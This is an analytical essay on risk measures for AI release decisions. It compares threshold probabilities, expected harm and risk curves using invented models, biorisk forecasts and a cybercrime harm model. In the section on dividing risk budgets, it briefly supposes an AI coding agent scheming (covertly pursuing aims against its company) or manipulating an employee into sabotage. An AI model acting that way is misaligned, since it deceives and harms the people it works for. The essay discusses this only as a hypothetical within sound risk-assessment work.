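# Choosing a risk measure for deciding whether to release a powerful AI model

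## The release decision and the distribution of harm

A risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible losses, each with its own probability, into a single number. Banks use such rules to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year, and safety engineers use them to judge whether a reactor or an aircraft may operate. A company deciding whether to release a powerful AI model faces the same kind of decision. Once released, the model may do no harm, or it may help criminals steal more than they otherwise would. There is also a chance, which nobody can estimate well, that it helps someone carry out an attack far worse than any before it. The company needs a way to combine these possibilities before it can say whether the risk is too high, and the available measures give different answers, sometimes very different ones.

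*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI would offer its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic would offer Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the launches were postponed because the safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse.

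### What the developer chooses between

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted model releases into six levels, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one whose components are all free to download. Four options are enough to show how the risk changes. The developer can withhold the model, give access to selected users, run it as a public service, or publish its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model on their own machines.

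A developer's own staff still use a model it withholds, and thieves may still want to steal it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Limiting access to selected users keeps the number of possible misusers small, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw access. But Solaiman points out that approved users can share their screens or passwords, or pass on the weights if they have them. In 2022 the company Stability AI first released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. An estimate for limited access therefore has to include some chance of the consequences of full access.

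A public service gives far more people access to the model, some of them malicious, but every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can watch for suspicious activity, limit how many requests each user sends, and close accounts, but it cannot rule out attacks that require only the ability to send queries.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over its use. Users can remove content filters, and the developer cannot see what they do or recall the copies. Large models need hardware that few people own, which limits how many people can run them unless they can rent it. In discussing DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that better reasoning makes misuse more practical where users can easily get round a model's refusals, and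 that further training by users can weaken any remaining protection.

So one model has at least four harm distributions, each giving the possible sizes of the harm and their probabilities. They probably differ in shape as well as in overall level. Moving from selected users to the public mainly adds attempts at misuse. Moving from a service to published weights means the developer can no longer interrupt an attempt halfway, which seems likely to matter most for the largest harms. A developer can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the model with outside partners in the meantime. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to re-test the affected components whenever the mode of release changes, which is sensible because the old estimate described a different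 distribution.

In a related argument about risk in general, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He writes that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them, so how they develop AI matters as well as whether they do. Amodei has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells AI models, but he is right on this narrow point. A developer can't apply a risk measure to a model until it has specified how it will release the model and with which safeguards.

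### What counts as harm

Let L be the harm to society that a release adds over a stated period, compared with not releasing, measured in one stated unit. L therefore excludes harm that would have happened without the release, harm outside the period, and harm that can't be expressed in that unit.

L is the harm that release adds, so it is the difference between the harm if the developer releases the model and the harm if it doesn't. Suppose that ransomware gangs would do $20 billion of damage next year if the developer withheld its model and $21 billion if the developer released it. Then L is $1 billion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach to misuse. It first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much language models add. A model that only repeats what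 cheap tools already do has an L close to zero, even if its abilities look alarming on their own.

People who agree to measure a model's risk against a baseline may still disagree about which baseline to use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The choice can decide the result. If ten successive releases each added $1 billion a year in harm over the one before, each would pass a limit of $2 billion when compared with its predecessor, but after the tenth the world would be $10 billion a year worse off than before the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but warns that harm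 can accumulate this way, especially for models with downloadable weights.

The baseline for L is the world in which this developer withholds this model and everything else already available stays available. This baseline suits the release decision, but it means L can miss the slow accumulation just described, so a developer that sets a limit on L must also track the running total. Withholding the model has an L of zero by definition. L excludes harm that the model does inside the company because that harm would happen with or without a release, but it could still be large. Deciding whether to train the model or use it internally requires a separate baseline.

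A release may also prevent harm. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. The simplest approach is to count the attacks a release prevents as benefits and include only the harm it causes in L. Otherwise a prevented attack could count twice, once as a reduction in L and once as a benefit weighed against L.

A probability of harm means little without a time period. American aviation rules state the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and British nuclear rules state the risk of death per plant-year. For AI models, a year is a natural choice, but it understates the risk of publishing weights because people will still have the copies after the year ends.

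Choosing the unit for L is harder. Dollars make a fraud and a power cut comparable, and they can cover deaths if the developer puts a price on a life, a moral judgement it has to make before applying any risk measure. Ziosi and colleagues observe that economic damage, physical injury, the erosion of trust and violations of rights may have no common scale, and a dollar figure for L leaves out any harm that nobody has managed to price.

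Finally, L counts society's losses, whoever bears them. The developer's own losses are a poor substitute because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their company. Scripps News put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, so a harm of $1 trillion would not exceed what its shareholders could lose. Shareholders of a developer worth $50 billion could lose only a twentieth of that $1 trillion, and everyone else would bear the rest. A company that minimised its own expected losses would therefore give the least weight, relative to their size, to the largest harms. The revenue a developer forgoes by waiting is a cost to the developer but is not part of L.

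### Estimate, measure and decision rule

To decide whether to release a trained model, the developer has to estimate the distribution of harm, summarise it with a risk measure, and apply a decision rule to the result. People often conflate these steps, and then argue about a release without noticing which step they disagree on.

How likely a release is to lead to $1 billion of harm, or $100 billion, is a question of fact, even when the evidence is poor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes increasingly complete levels of answer, taken from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At one of the lowest levels, an analyst identifies only the worst case. At a higher level, the analyst gives a single best estimate, such as the mean. Above that is a full risk curve, which shows the probability that damage will reach or exceed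 any given amount. At the highest level, a family of such curves also shows how far the experts or data sources differ.

An analyst who reports only a worst case or only a mean has already chosen a risk measure for the decision-maker. To leave that choice open, the analyst has to report a risk curve, because nobody can recover the rest of the distribution from either number alone.

Choosing a risk measure requires a judgement about what matters in the distribution of harm. The developer must decide whether a harm ten times as large should count ten times as much or more, and whether outcomes below some size should count at all. More data on hackers or pathogens will not settle these questions. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk management does not require a single value, and that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. But any limit must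 apply to a specific measure, and a developer that reports two measures must still say what it will do when one is under its limit and the other is over.

The simplest rule for deciding whether to release a model is to compare its risk score with a threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation has set its risk threshold at 0.25. Testing and field data yield a score of 0.18 for its system, so the organisation considers the system acceptable to deploy. Whether that result is reassuring depends on what the 0.18 is. It could be a probability of some harm, an average over many harms, or a weighted index of test results, and a system could score 0.18 on one of these and far above 0.25 on another.

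Most real decisions also weigh benefits. Published weights let outsiders study and audit a model, and they spread power that would otherwise be concentrated in a few large companies, which Solaiman counts among the main arguments for openness. Waiting also has drawbacks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Two developers could accept the same estimate and use the same risk measure, and one could still reasonably release its model while the other held back, because the first model was expected to greatly benefit medicine and the second to improve advertising slightly.

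Policymakers in many areas use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues consider it a poor fit where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, and mention alternatives such as testing each option against many plausible futures. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers would no longer make the whole decision themselves. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with levels of tolerable risk that society had set in advance. Most leading developers currently define their limits in terms of a model's capabilities, which they use as a stand-in for harm.

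### What the standards leave open

A developer might hope to find the right measure in an official definition of risk. The best-known definitions stop just short of supplying one. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. A sentence later risk is "a function of" the same two things. Which function, the chapter leaves to the reader. It also declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. (NIST is revising the framework.)

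The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define risk similarly in Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards. As quoted by Touzet and colleagues, it combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. Touzet and colleagues find that definition less useful for advanced AI, whose dangers extend beyond the organisation to society. NIST borrows from ISO 31000 but also counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet.

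More than one way of combining probability and severity satisfies the definitions. Safety-critical industries often multiply the two, and many readers will assume multiplication is meant. Ziosi and colleagues list other measures that start from a probability distribution of consequences, including value at risk and conditional value at risk, which come from finance and describe the bad end of the distribution.

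Both NIST and Guide 51 are also worded as if there were one event with one probability and one magnitude. A release can lead to a small harm, a large one or anything between, each with its own probability, so a measure needs a rule for combining all these probabilities and magnitudes.

NIST says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease until the risks can be managed sufficiently. It is unclear whether a catastrophic risk is present when its probability is one in ten thousand. Depending on how strictly a developer reads the sentence, it could rule out releasing any model that could conceivably cause a disaster, or allow the release of almost anything.

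### Two models

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A developer has two models, A and B, and would release either in the same form and with the same benefits. The figures for L cover one year, and we assume the developer knows them exactly, though no real developer would.

| | Chance of harm over one year | Size of the harm if it happens | Chance of no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | $1 billion | 90% |
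| Model B | 0.01% | $1 trillion | 99.99% |

Model A might make ordinary network break-ins somewhat easier. Model B might be useless to ordinary criminals but give real help to the very rare person who is able and willing to attempt a catastrophe.

The risk curves of models A and B cross. For any amount up to $1 billion, the chance of at least that much harm is 10% with A and 0.01% with B. Above $1 billion, the chance is zero with A but stays at 0.01% with B up to $1 trillion. If one model's curve were higher at every amount, that model would be at least as risky as the other under any measure that never falls when harm becomes larger or more likely, and the choice of measure would hardly matter. Because these curves cross, which model counts as riskier depends on the measure.

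## Probability of harm

The simplest risk measure is P(L > t), the probability that the harm L from a release exceeds a stated amount t. At t = $0.5 billion, model A scores 10% and model B scores 0.01%, so A looks 1,000 times worse. At t = $10 billion, A scores zero while B still scores 0.01%, so the ranking reverses.

A developer that announces a "probability of harm" of 0.01% tells the public very little unless it also says which event it means, how large the harm must be to count, and what period the probability covers.

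### The event and the period

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also defines risk in terms of probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that "probability" can have more than one meaning. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It may also mean that it will rain for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

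The same ambiguity arises for an AI service. Suppose that one conversation in ten billion leads to a serious crime, and that the service handles a billion conversations a year. The probability of harm per conversation is then 0.00000001%. The probability that at least one conversation during the year leads to a serious crime is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 9.5%,

which is close to model A's 10%. Both figures are correct descriptions of the same service. For comparison, a yearly chance of 0.01%, like model B's, would correspond to one conversation in ten trillion.

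This conversion assumes that conversations go wrong independently of one another, which may be false. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way round the safeguards and shares it, after which one conversation in a hundred million leads to a serious crime. Otherwise, no conversation leads to one. The average per conversation is still one in ten billion, but the yearly chance of at least one such crime falls from 9.5% to about 1%. In a year when someone does share a way round the safeguards, about ten such crimes would be expected. Converting a per-conversation figure into a yearly one therefore requires some idea of how failures cluster.

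The yearly figure still differs from P(L > t), because L is the total harm over the year. A million frauds of $1,000 each add up to $1 billion, even if no single conversation does more than $1,000 of damage. Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the accumulated effect may be large.

A company can choose the event that gives it a low score. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and worry about it because the Act leaves much of the assessment to companies. They recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation. For a release decision, the total over the year seems the right event to put first. The per-conversation figure still helps engineers check whether a new filter works.

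The period a probability covers needs the same care. A 10% chance of harm each year becomes a 41% chance over five years if the years are independent. On the same assumption, a 10% chance over five years is only about 2% a year.

### A limit without a scale of severity

Using P(L > t) requires people to sort outcomes into those above the threshold t and those below it, but not to say how much worse a loss of $100 billion is than one of $20 billion. They can sort outcomes this way even when the harms have no common unit.

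In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for unacceptable harm for an invented company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This definition doesn't require putting a price on a life. It treats one death and a loss of $11 million alike, since either exceeds the limit, but it doesn't specify how ten deaths compare with a loss of $1 billion.

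Under the resulting limit, the chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months must be below 1 in 10,000. The agent works for three months, but Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole lifetime of the products it helps to build. A developer that publishes a model's weights could use the same approach to count harm after the first year.

How high to set t depends on who is deciding. The safety team in the exercise began with Google DeepMind's existing safety case for the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5. That safety case concerned "severe harm", which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion. This is a hundred times RobotCorp's limit and, as they observe, far more than many customers would accept. Some legislators have written their own thresholds into law.

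The measure is adequate when every harm above t is intolerable at the probability in question, because distinguishing between such harms would not change the decision. Human extinction is the clearest case, because there is no larger harm to distinguish it from. Such a threshold can also save work. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator judges severity first and then estimates probabilities only for the systems that could do serious harm. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way, since it bans some practices without requiring an estimate of how likely the harm is. A developer using P(L > t) also considers severity first but, unlike those bans, goes on to estimate the probability.

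### Dividing a limit among causes

A developer can also divide a limit on a probability among the possible causes of harm. Barrett and colleagues did this with RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000. They allotted 1 in 20,000 to harm that involves human malice and the same to harm that does not. They then split the second share into 1 in 40,000 each for the agent's mistakes and for scheming, by which they mean that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim at odds with the company's. Different teams can then work on different causes, each knowing how much risk it may leave.

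For the shares to add up, Barrett and colleagues require every harmful scenario to go into exactly one branch, and they assign a scenario with several causes to the branch for its dominant cause. Counting a scenario twice would do little damage, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total would only overstate the risk. Missing a scenario is more dangerous because the total then leaves out a real risk. For example, an agent might manipulate an employee into sabotage. If the team working on malice treats this as scheming and the team working on scheming treats it as malice, nobody estimates it, and the budget appears to hold when it doesn't. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested their rule on hybrid cases. When they compared their safety case with guidance on human insiders, they found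 that people and AI systems may cause harm together, sometimes without the people realising it.

Harms can also be missed when each is below the threshold but their total is above it. Suppose mistakes cost RobotCorp $6 million and scheming costs it another $6 million. Neither team sees a loss above $10 million in its own branch, but the company has lost $12 million. When a developer sets a budget for P(L > t), someone should therefore check the total loss as well as the loss from each cause, and also the running total across the developer's releases.

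RobotCorp's budget has two further problems. The scheming branch splits into harm that travels through the robots' software and harm that the agent does directly to the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues have not yet set the allocations for these two routes, but their limit for the software route is already 1 in 40,000, the entire allowance for scheming, which leaves nothing for the other route. They also have no derivation for the overall figure of 1 in 10,000, which they list as an open weakness. These gaps are unsurprising, since the safety case is fictional and unfinished, and supports only a decision to fund more work. But dividing up a total is much easier than justifying it, and a real developer could spend months on the branches without examining the basis for the total.

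### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In one area, biological risk, researchers have asked experts for a probability with the event, the threshold and the period all fixed. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked both groups how the answer would change if large language models acquired various abilities.

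According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The institute treats this as a sign that experts underestimate what the models can do. The 1.5% is still a forecast, and the test result doesn't confirm it.

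In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% on the further assumptions that AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and that the law would require companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures remove most of the added risk, but not all.

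To estimate L, a developer would use the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% rather than either figure alone. Even this increase differs from P(L > 100,000 deaths). If an epidemic would have killed 90,000 people without AI and kills 110,000 with it, the total crosses the threshold, but AI has added only 20,000 deaths. The forecasts also cover AI models in general, so the share of the increase due to any one release would be smaller.

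The estimates change with new evidence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a follow-up from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the chance of an outbreak would double if a later trial found a fivefold improvement in people's skills.

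### Harm beyond the threshold

An epidemic that kills 100,001 people counts the same in these forecasts as one that kills 50 million. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts AI test results into risk estimates, considers a scenario in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates that increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 10,000 by the increase of 0.5 percentage points gives roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. If the average epidemic killed 200,000 instead, the same increase would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a reader who saw only the two percentages could not tell which case applied.

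This is the main objection to P(L > t). Suppose the developer of models A and B adopted RobotCorp's limit. Over three months, model A has about a 2.6% chance of doing more than $10 million of harm, so it fails by a wide margin. Model B's chance is about 1 in 40,000, a quarter of what the limit allows, so it passes. The developer would release the model that could do $1 trillion of harm and hold back the one that could do $1 billion. That might be the right decision if model B's probability of harm is low enough, but the developer would have made it without considering the $1 trillion.

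A small reduction in harm can also lower the score more than a large one. A safeguard that cut model B's worst outcome from $1 trillion to $20 billion would leave the model's score at t = $10 billion unchanged, while one that cut a model's worst outcome from $11 billion to $9 billion would reduce that model's score to zero.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected both average severity and the probability of crossing a threshold for the same set of risks. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 AI risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they distributed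 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, on the assumption that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards.

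| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, ties for first on average severity but ranks below power centralisation on the chance of catastrophe. False information is in the top five at 12.8%, but AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones are not, although the experts gave them about a 17% chance of catastrophe. The intervals overlap considerably, so the exact order is uncertain.

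Models A and B illustrate why such rankings can differ. On the financial part of this scale, a loss of $1 billion is severe (4) and a loss of $1 trillion is catastrophic (5). Model A has a 10% chance of a 4 and a 90% chance of a 1, so its average is 1.3. Model B's average is 1.0004. A is therefore worse by average severity, but B is worse by the chance of catastrophe, since A has no chance of causing one. Averaging level numbers is peculiar in any case, because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor, even though the first spans billions of dollars and the second only thousands.

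Saeri and colleagues also raised their planned threshold for catastrophic financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between severe and catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. One of these defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The threshold probably explains some of the difference from the Delphi panel's estimates. The choice of participants may also explain some of it, since the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

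Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, five remained above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. The chance of at least one catastrophe among the 18 depends on how the risks are related. If each had a chance of exactly 10%, the combined chance would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they were all the same catastrophe under different names. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap, since an AI that helped to make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. None of these figures measures L for a single release, because they cover all the harm from AI over five years.

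### Several thresholds

Using several values of t can answer the objection that P(L > t) ignores the size of the harm. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) starts from forecasts of the yearly chance that a genetically engineered pandemic kills more than 1% of people, more than 10%, and everyone. Subtracting the chance of more than 10% from the chance of more than 1% gives the chance of a death toll between 1% and 10%. The paper assigns an average death rate to each band, such as 2% for this one, and uses these to calculate an average yearly death rate. The band averages are rough, especially the 20% used for everything between 10% and 100%, but the three thresholds recover a good part of the missing information about size.

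They also show where forecasters disagree. The estimates of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, are consistent with a rough doubling of the yearly risk of dying from an engineered pathogen, and those of domain experts with a roughly sixfold increase. The two groups disagree much more about extinction. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.0002% a year, and experts put it at 0.0228%, more than a hundred times as high.

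With enough thresholds, the developer has the whole risk curve, also called an exceedance curve, which includes all the information about the size of the harm. To make a decision, the developer can set a limit at several points along the curve. The limits below are invented.

| Threshold t | Highest chance allowed in a year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 5% | 10% | 0.01% |
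| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0 | 0.01% |
| $500 billion | 0.001% | 0 | 0.01% |

Model A fails at the first threshold and model B at the third. This is more useful than one score because the developer can see what to fix. Model A needs safeguards against common misuse, such as better monitoring of ordinary users. Model B needs safeguards that make the extreme case ten times less likely, which may mean restricting who can use the model.

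But the table doesn't show which model is riskier overall. Both fail, and a developer that could release only one would need some way to weigh a breach at $0.5 billion against a breach at $500 billion. The limits provide part of an answer. Between the second and third rows, the harm rises fiftyfold while the permitted chance falls a hundredfold, so whoever set the limits regarded the larger harm as more than fifty times as bad. Using several thresholds forces the developer to say, at least implicitly, how much worse one harm is than another, which it could avoid with a single threshold.

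## Expected harm

Expected harm is the average of L, with each possible size of harm weighted by its probability:

E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Model A has an expected harm of 10% × $1 billion = $100 million a year. Model B has an expected harm of 0.01% × $1 trillion, which is also $100 million a year. Any limit on expected harm would therefore allow a developer to release both models or neither.

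Expected harm is also the area under the risk curve, so it takes account of every threshold. The areas for A and B are equal, although A's curve is higher and B's extends to larger losses. Expected harm therefore avoids the main defect of P(L > t). The safeguard that cut B's worst outcome to $20 billion did not change its score at t = $10 billion, but it lowers B's expected harm from $100 million to $2 million.

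Expected harms from different causes add up to the total expected harm, even when the causes are related. A developer can therefore divide a budget of expected harm among its teams, or keep a running total across releases, while still counting the many small harms that a threshold leaves out.

### The case for treating A and B alike

Suppose someone makes a long series of choices like the one between A and B. Choosing the option with the lower expected harm every time gives the lowest expected total. If the choices are independent, the law of large numbers makes the actual total likely to be close to the expected total. Someone who accepted higher expected harm each time to avoid models like B would then almost certainly end up with more harm overall. Insurers price car and fire policies on this reasoning, which works as long as no single claim is large compared with their reserves.

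How many choices count as "numerous" depends on the model. Across 900 independent releases like A, the standard deviation of the total harm is 10% of its expected value. Reaching the same precision takes about a million releases like B. The expected total after 100 releases is $10 billion for either model. With A, the actual total will usually fall within a few billion dollars of that. With B, it has a 99% chance of being zero and a 1% chance of being $1 trillion or more.

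Pooling risks evens out losses only when the risks are of comparable size. A thousand decisions that could each cost $1 billion at worst do little to smooth out one that could cost $1 trillion. This weakens one defence of risk neutrality, which is that model B should be pooled with the thousands of other risks society takes, such as dams, medicines and power stations, and not just with the developer's other releases.

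Releases are probably not independent. If one trick gets round the safeguards of many models, or many developers overlook the same dangerous ability, the harms will happen together. If a hundred models like A would all fail for the same reason, there is a 10% chance that they do $100 billion of harm in total and a 90% chance that they do none. The expected total is still $10 billion, but releasing many models no longer brings the actual total close to it.

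The argument also holds only if the series continues after the worst outcome. A loss of $1 trillion is roughly 1% of what the world produces in a year, so society would survive it and continue making decisions. If the worst outcome were instead the end of civilisation, with the same 0.01% chance per release, ten thousand releases would have a 63% chance of causing it, after which there would be no more decisions to average over.

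Repetition is therefore a good reason to judge models like A by expected harm, but a much weaker reason to judge models like B that way. A developer that still treats the two alike is assuming that a harm 1,000 times as large is exactly 1,000 times as bad, which no number of releases can confirm.

### From attacks to dollars

In practice, a developer has to calculate expected harm from quantities it can estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to do this for misuse. It aims to make different AI companies' thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm.

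Their model starts by dividing misuse into pathways, such as stealing passwords by email or holding a large company's data to ransom. The expected yearly harm from each pathway is

attempts per year × probability of success × average harm per success.

An analyst estimates the expected harm from each pathway twice, once without AI assistance (the baseline) and once with it. Subtracting the baseline from the second estimate gives the harm that AI adds on that pathway, and summing these differences across pathways gives the total added harm. The analyst then multiplies this total by an exposure factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public service, lower when the developer restricts access, and higher when it publishes the weights.

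The baseline for cybercrime is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this sum among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker. In the lowest tier, 10% of 80 million attempts a year at password theft succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. In the highest tier, 10% of 12 attempts a year to compromise a whole country's systems succeed, and each success costs $10 billion, for a total of $12 billion. The strength of expected harm is that it puts eight million small thefts and roughly one national disaster a year on the same scale, though some people distrust it for that reason.

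They then ask what a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview would add. Anthropic released this model in April 2026, and it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. On the password pathway, they assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed:

16,000,000 × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

For ransomware against large companies, they assume 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and take the success rate of 60% from the simulated attack:

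5,000 × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion.

Over all ten pathways the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year under public access.

About a quarter of this total, $18 billion, depends on the ability that makes Mythos Preview alarming. It comes from the two pathways that use the result of the simulated attack. A model that never completed that attack would still have an expected harm of $49.9 billion. Of this, $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total, comes from the two lowest tiers, which cover ordinary fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. The two highest tiers add only $0.25 billion, because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives little help with the most sophisticated operations.

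The $67.9 billion is also not quite L, because it compares the model with a world in which attackers have no AI, and L uses a different baseline. By the same calculation, a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, adds $55.9 billion. If the public could already use such a model, releasing Mythos Preview would add the difference, about $12 billion.

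On the other hand, the calculation counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible but assumes that the success rate of existing attempts stays the same. Criminals who already steal passwords would presumably use the new model too. If existing attempts in the three lowest tiers succeeded as often as the new ones, the calculation's own figures would add about $96 billion, for a total of about $164 billion.

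### Which inputs are assumptions

Anterola and colleagues took the $500 billion baseline total and the results of the simulated attack from outside sources and chose the other inputs themselves. They picked attempts, success rates and losses for the ten pathways to make the baseline sum to $500 billion, so ordinary crime's large share is a modelling choice rather than a finding. They also assumed the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates with AI, and all the exposure factors. They acknowledge this, call the figures illustrative, and advise against using them in release decisions without independent validation.

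Even the measured input is uncertain. The 60% success rate comes from six successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the attempts were made on a simulated network rather than a real company's. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same probability by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the expected harm from the two pathways for large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

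The estimates also assume no benefit for defenders, although a model that finds weaknesses can help repair them. If better defence cancelled half of the harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Leaving prevented attacks out of L is appropriate, provided that the developer counts them among the benefits.

The estimates still allow a rough comparison with a yardstick of $1 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues borrow from a Californian law that applies the figure to a single incident. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the interval, public access still adds $13.6 billion. Their guesses about AI's effect would have to be more than 13 times too high to bring that below the yardstick. The margin is much thinner, at about $2.4 billion, when the comparison is with a world that already has GPT-5.5.

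### Exposure by form of release

The exposure factors turn one estimate into five.

| Form of release | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
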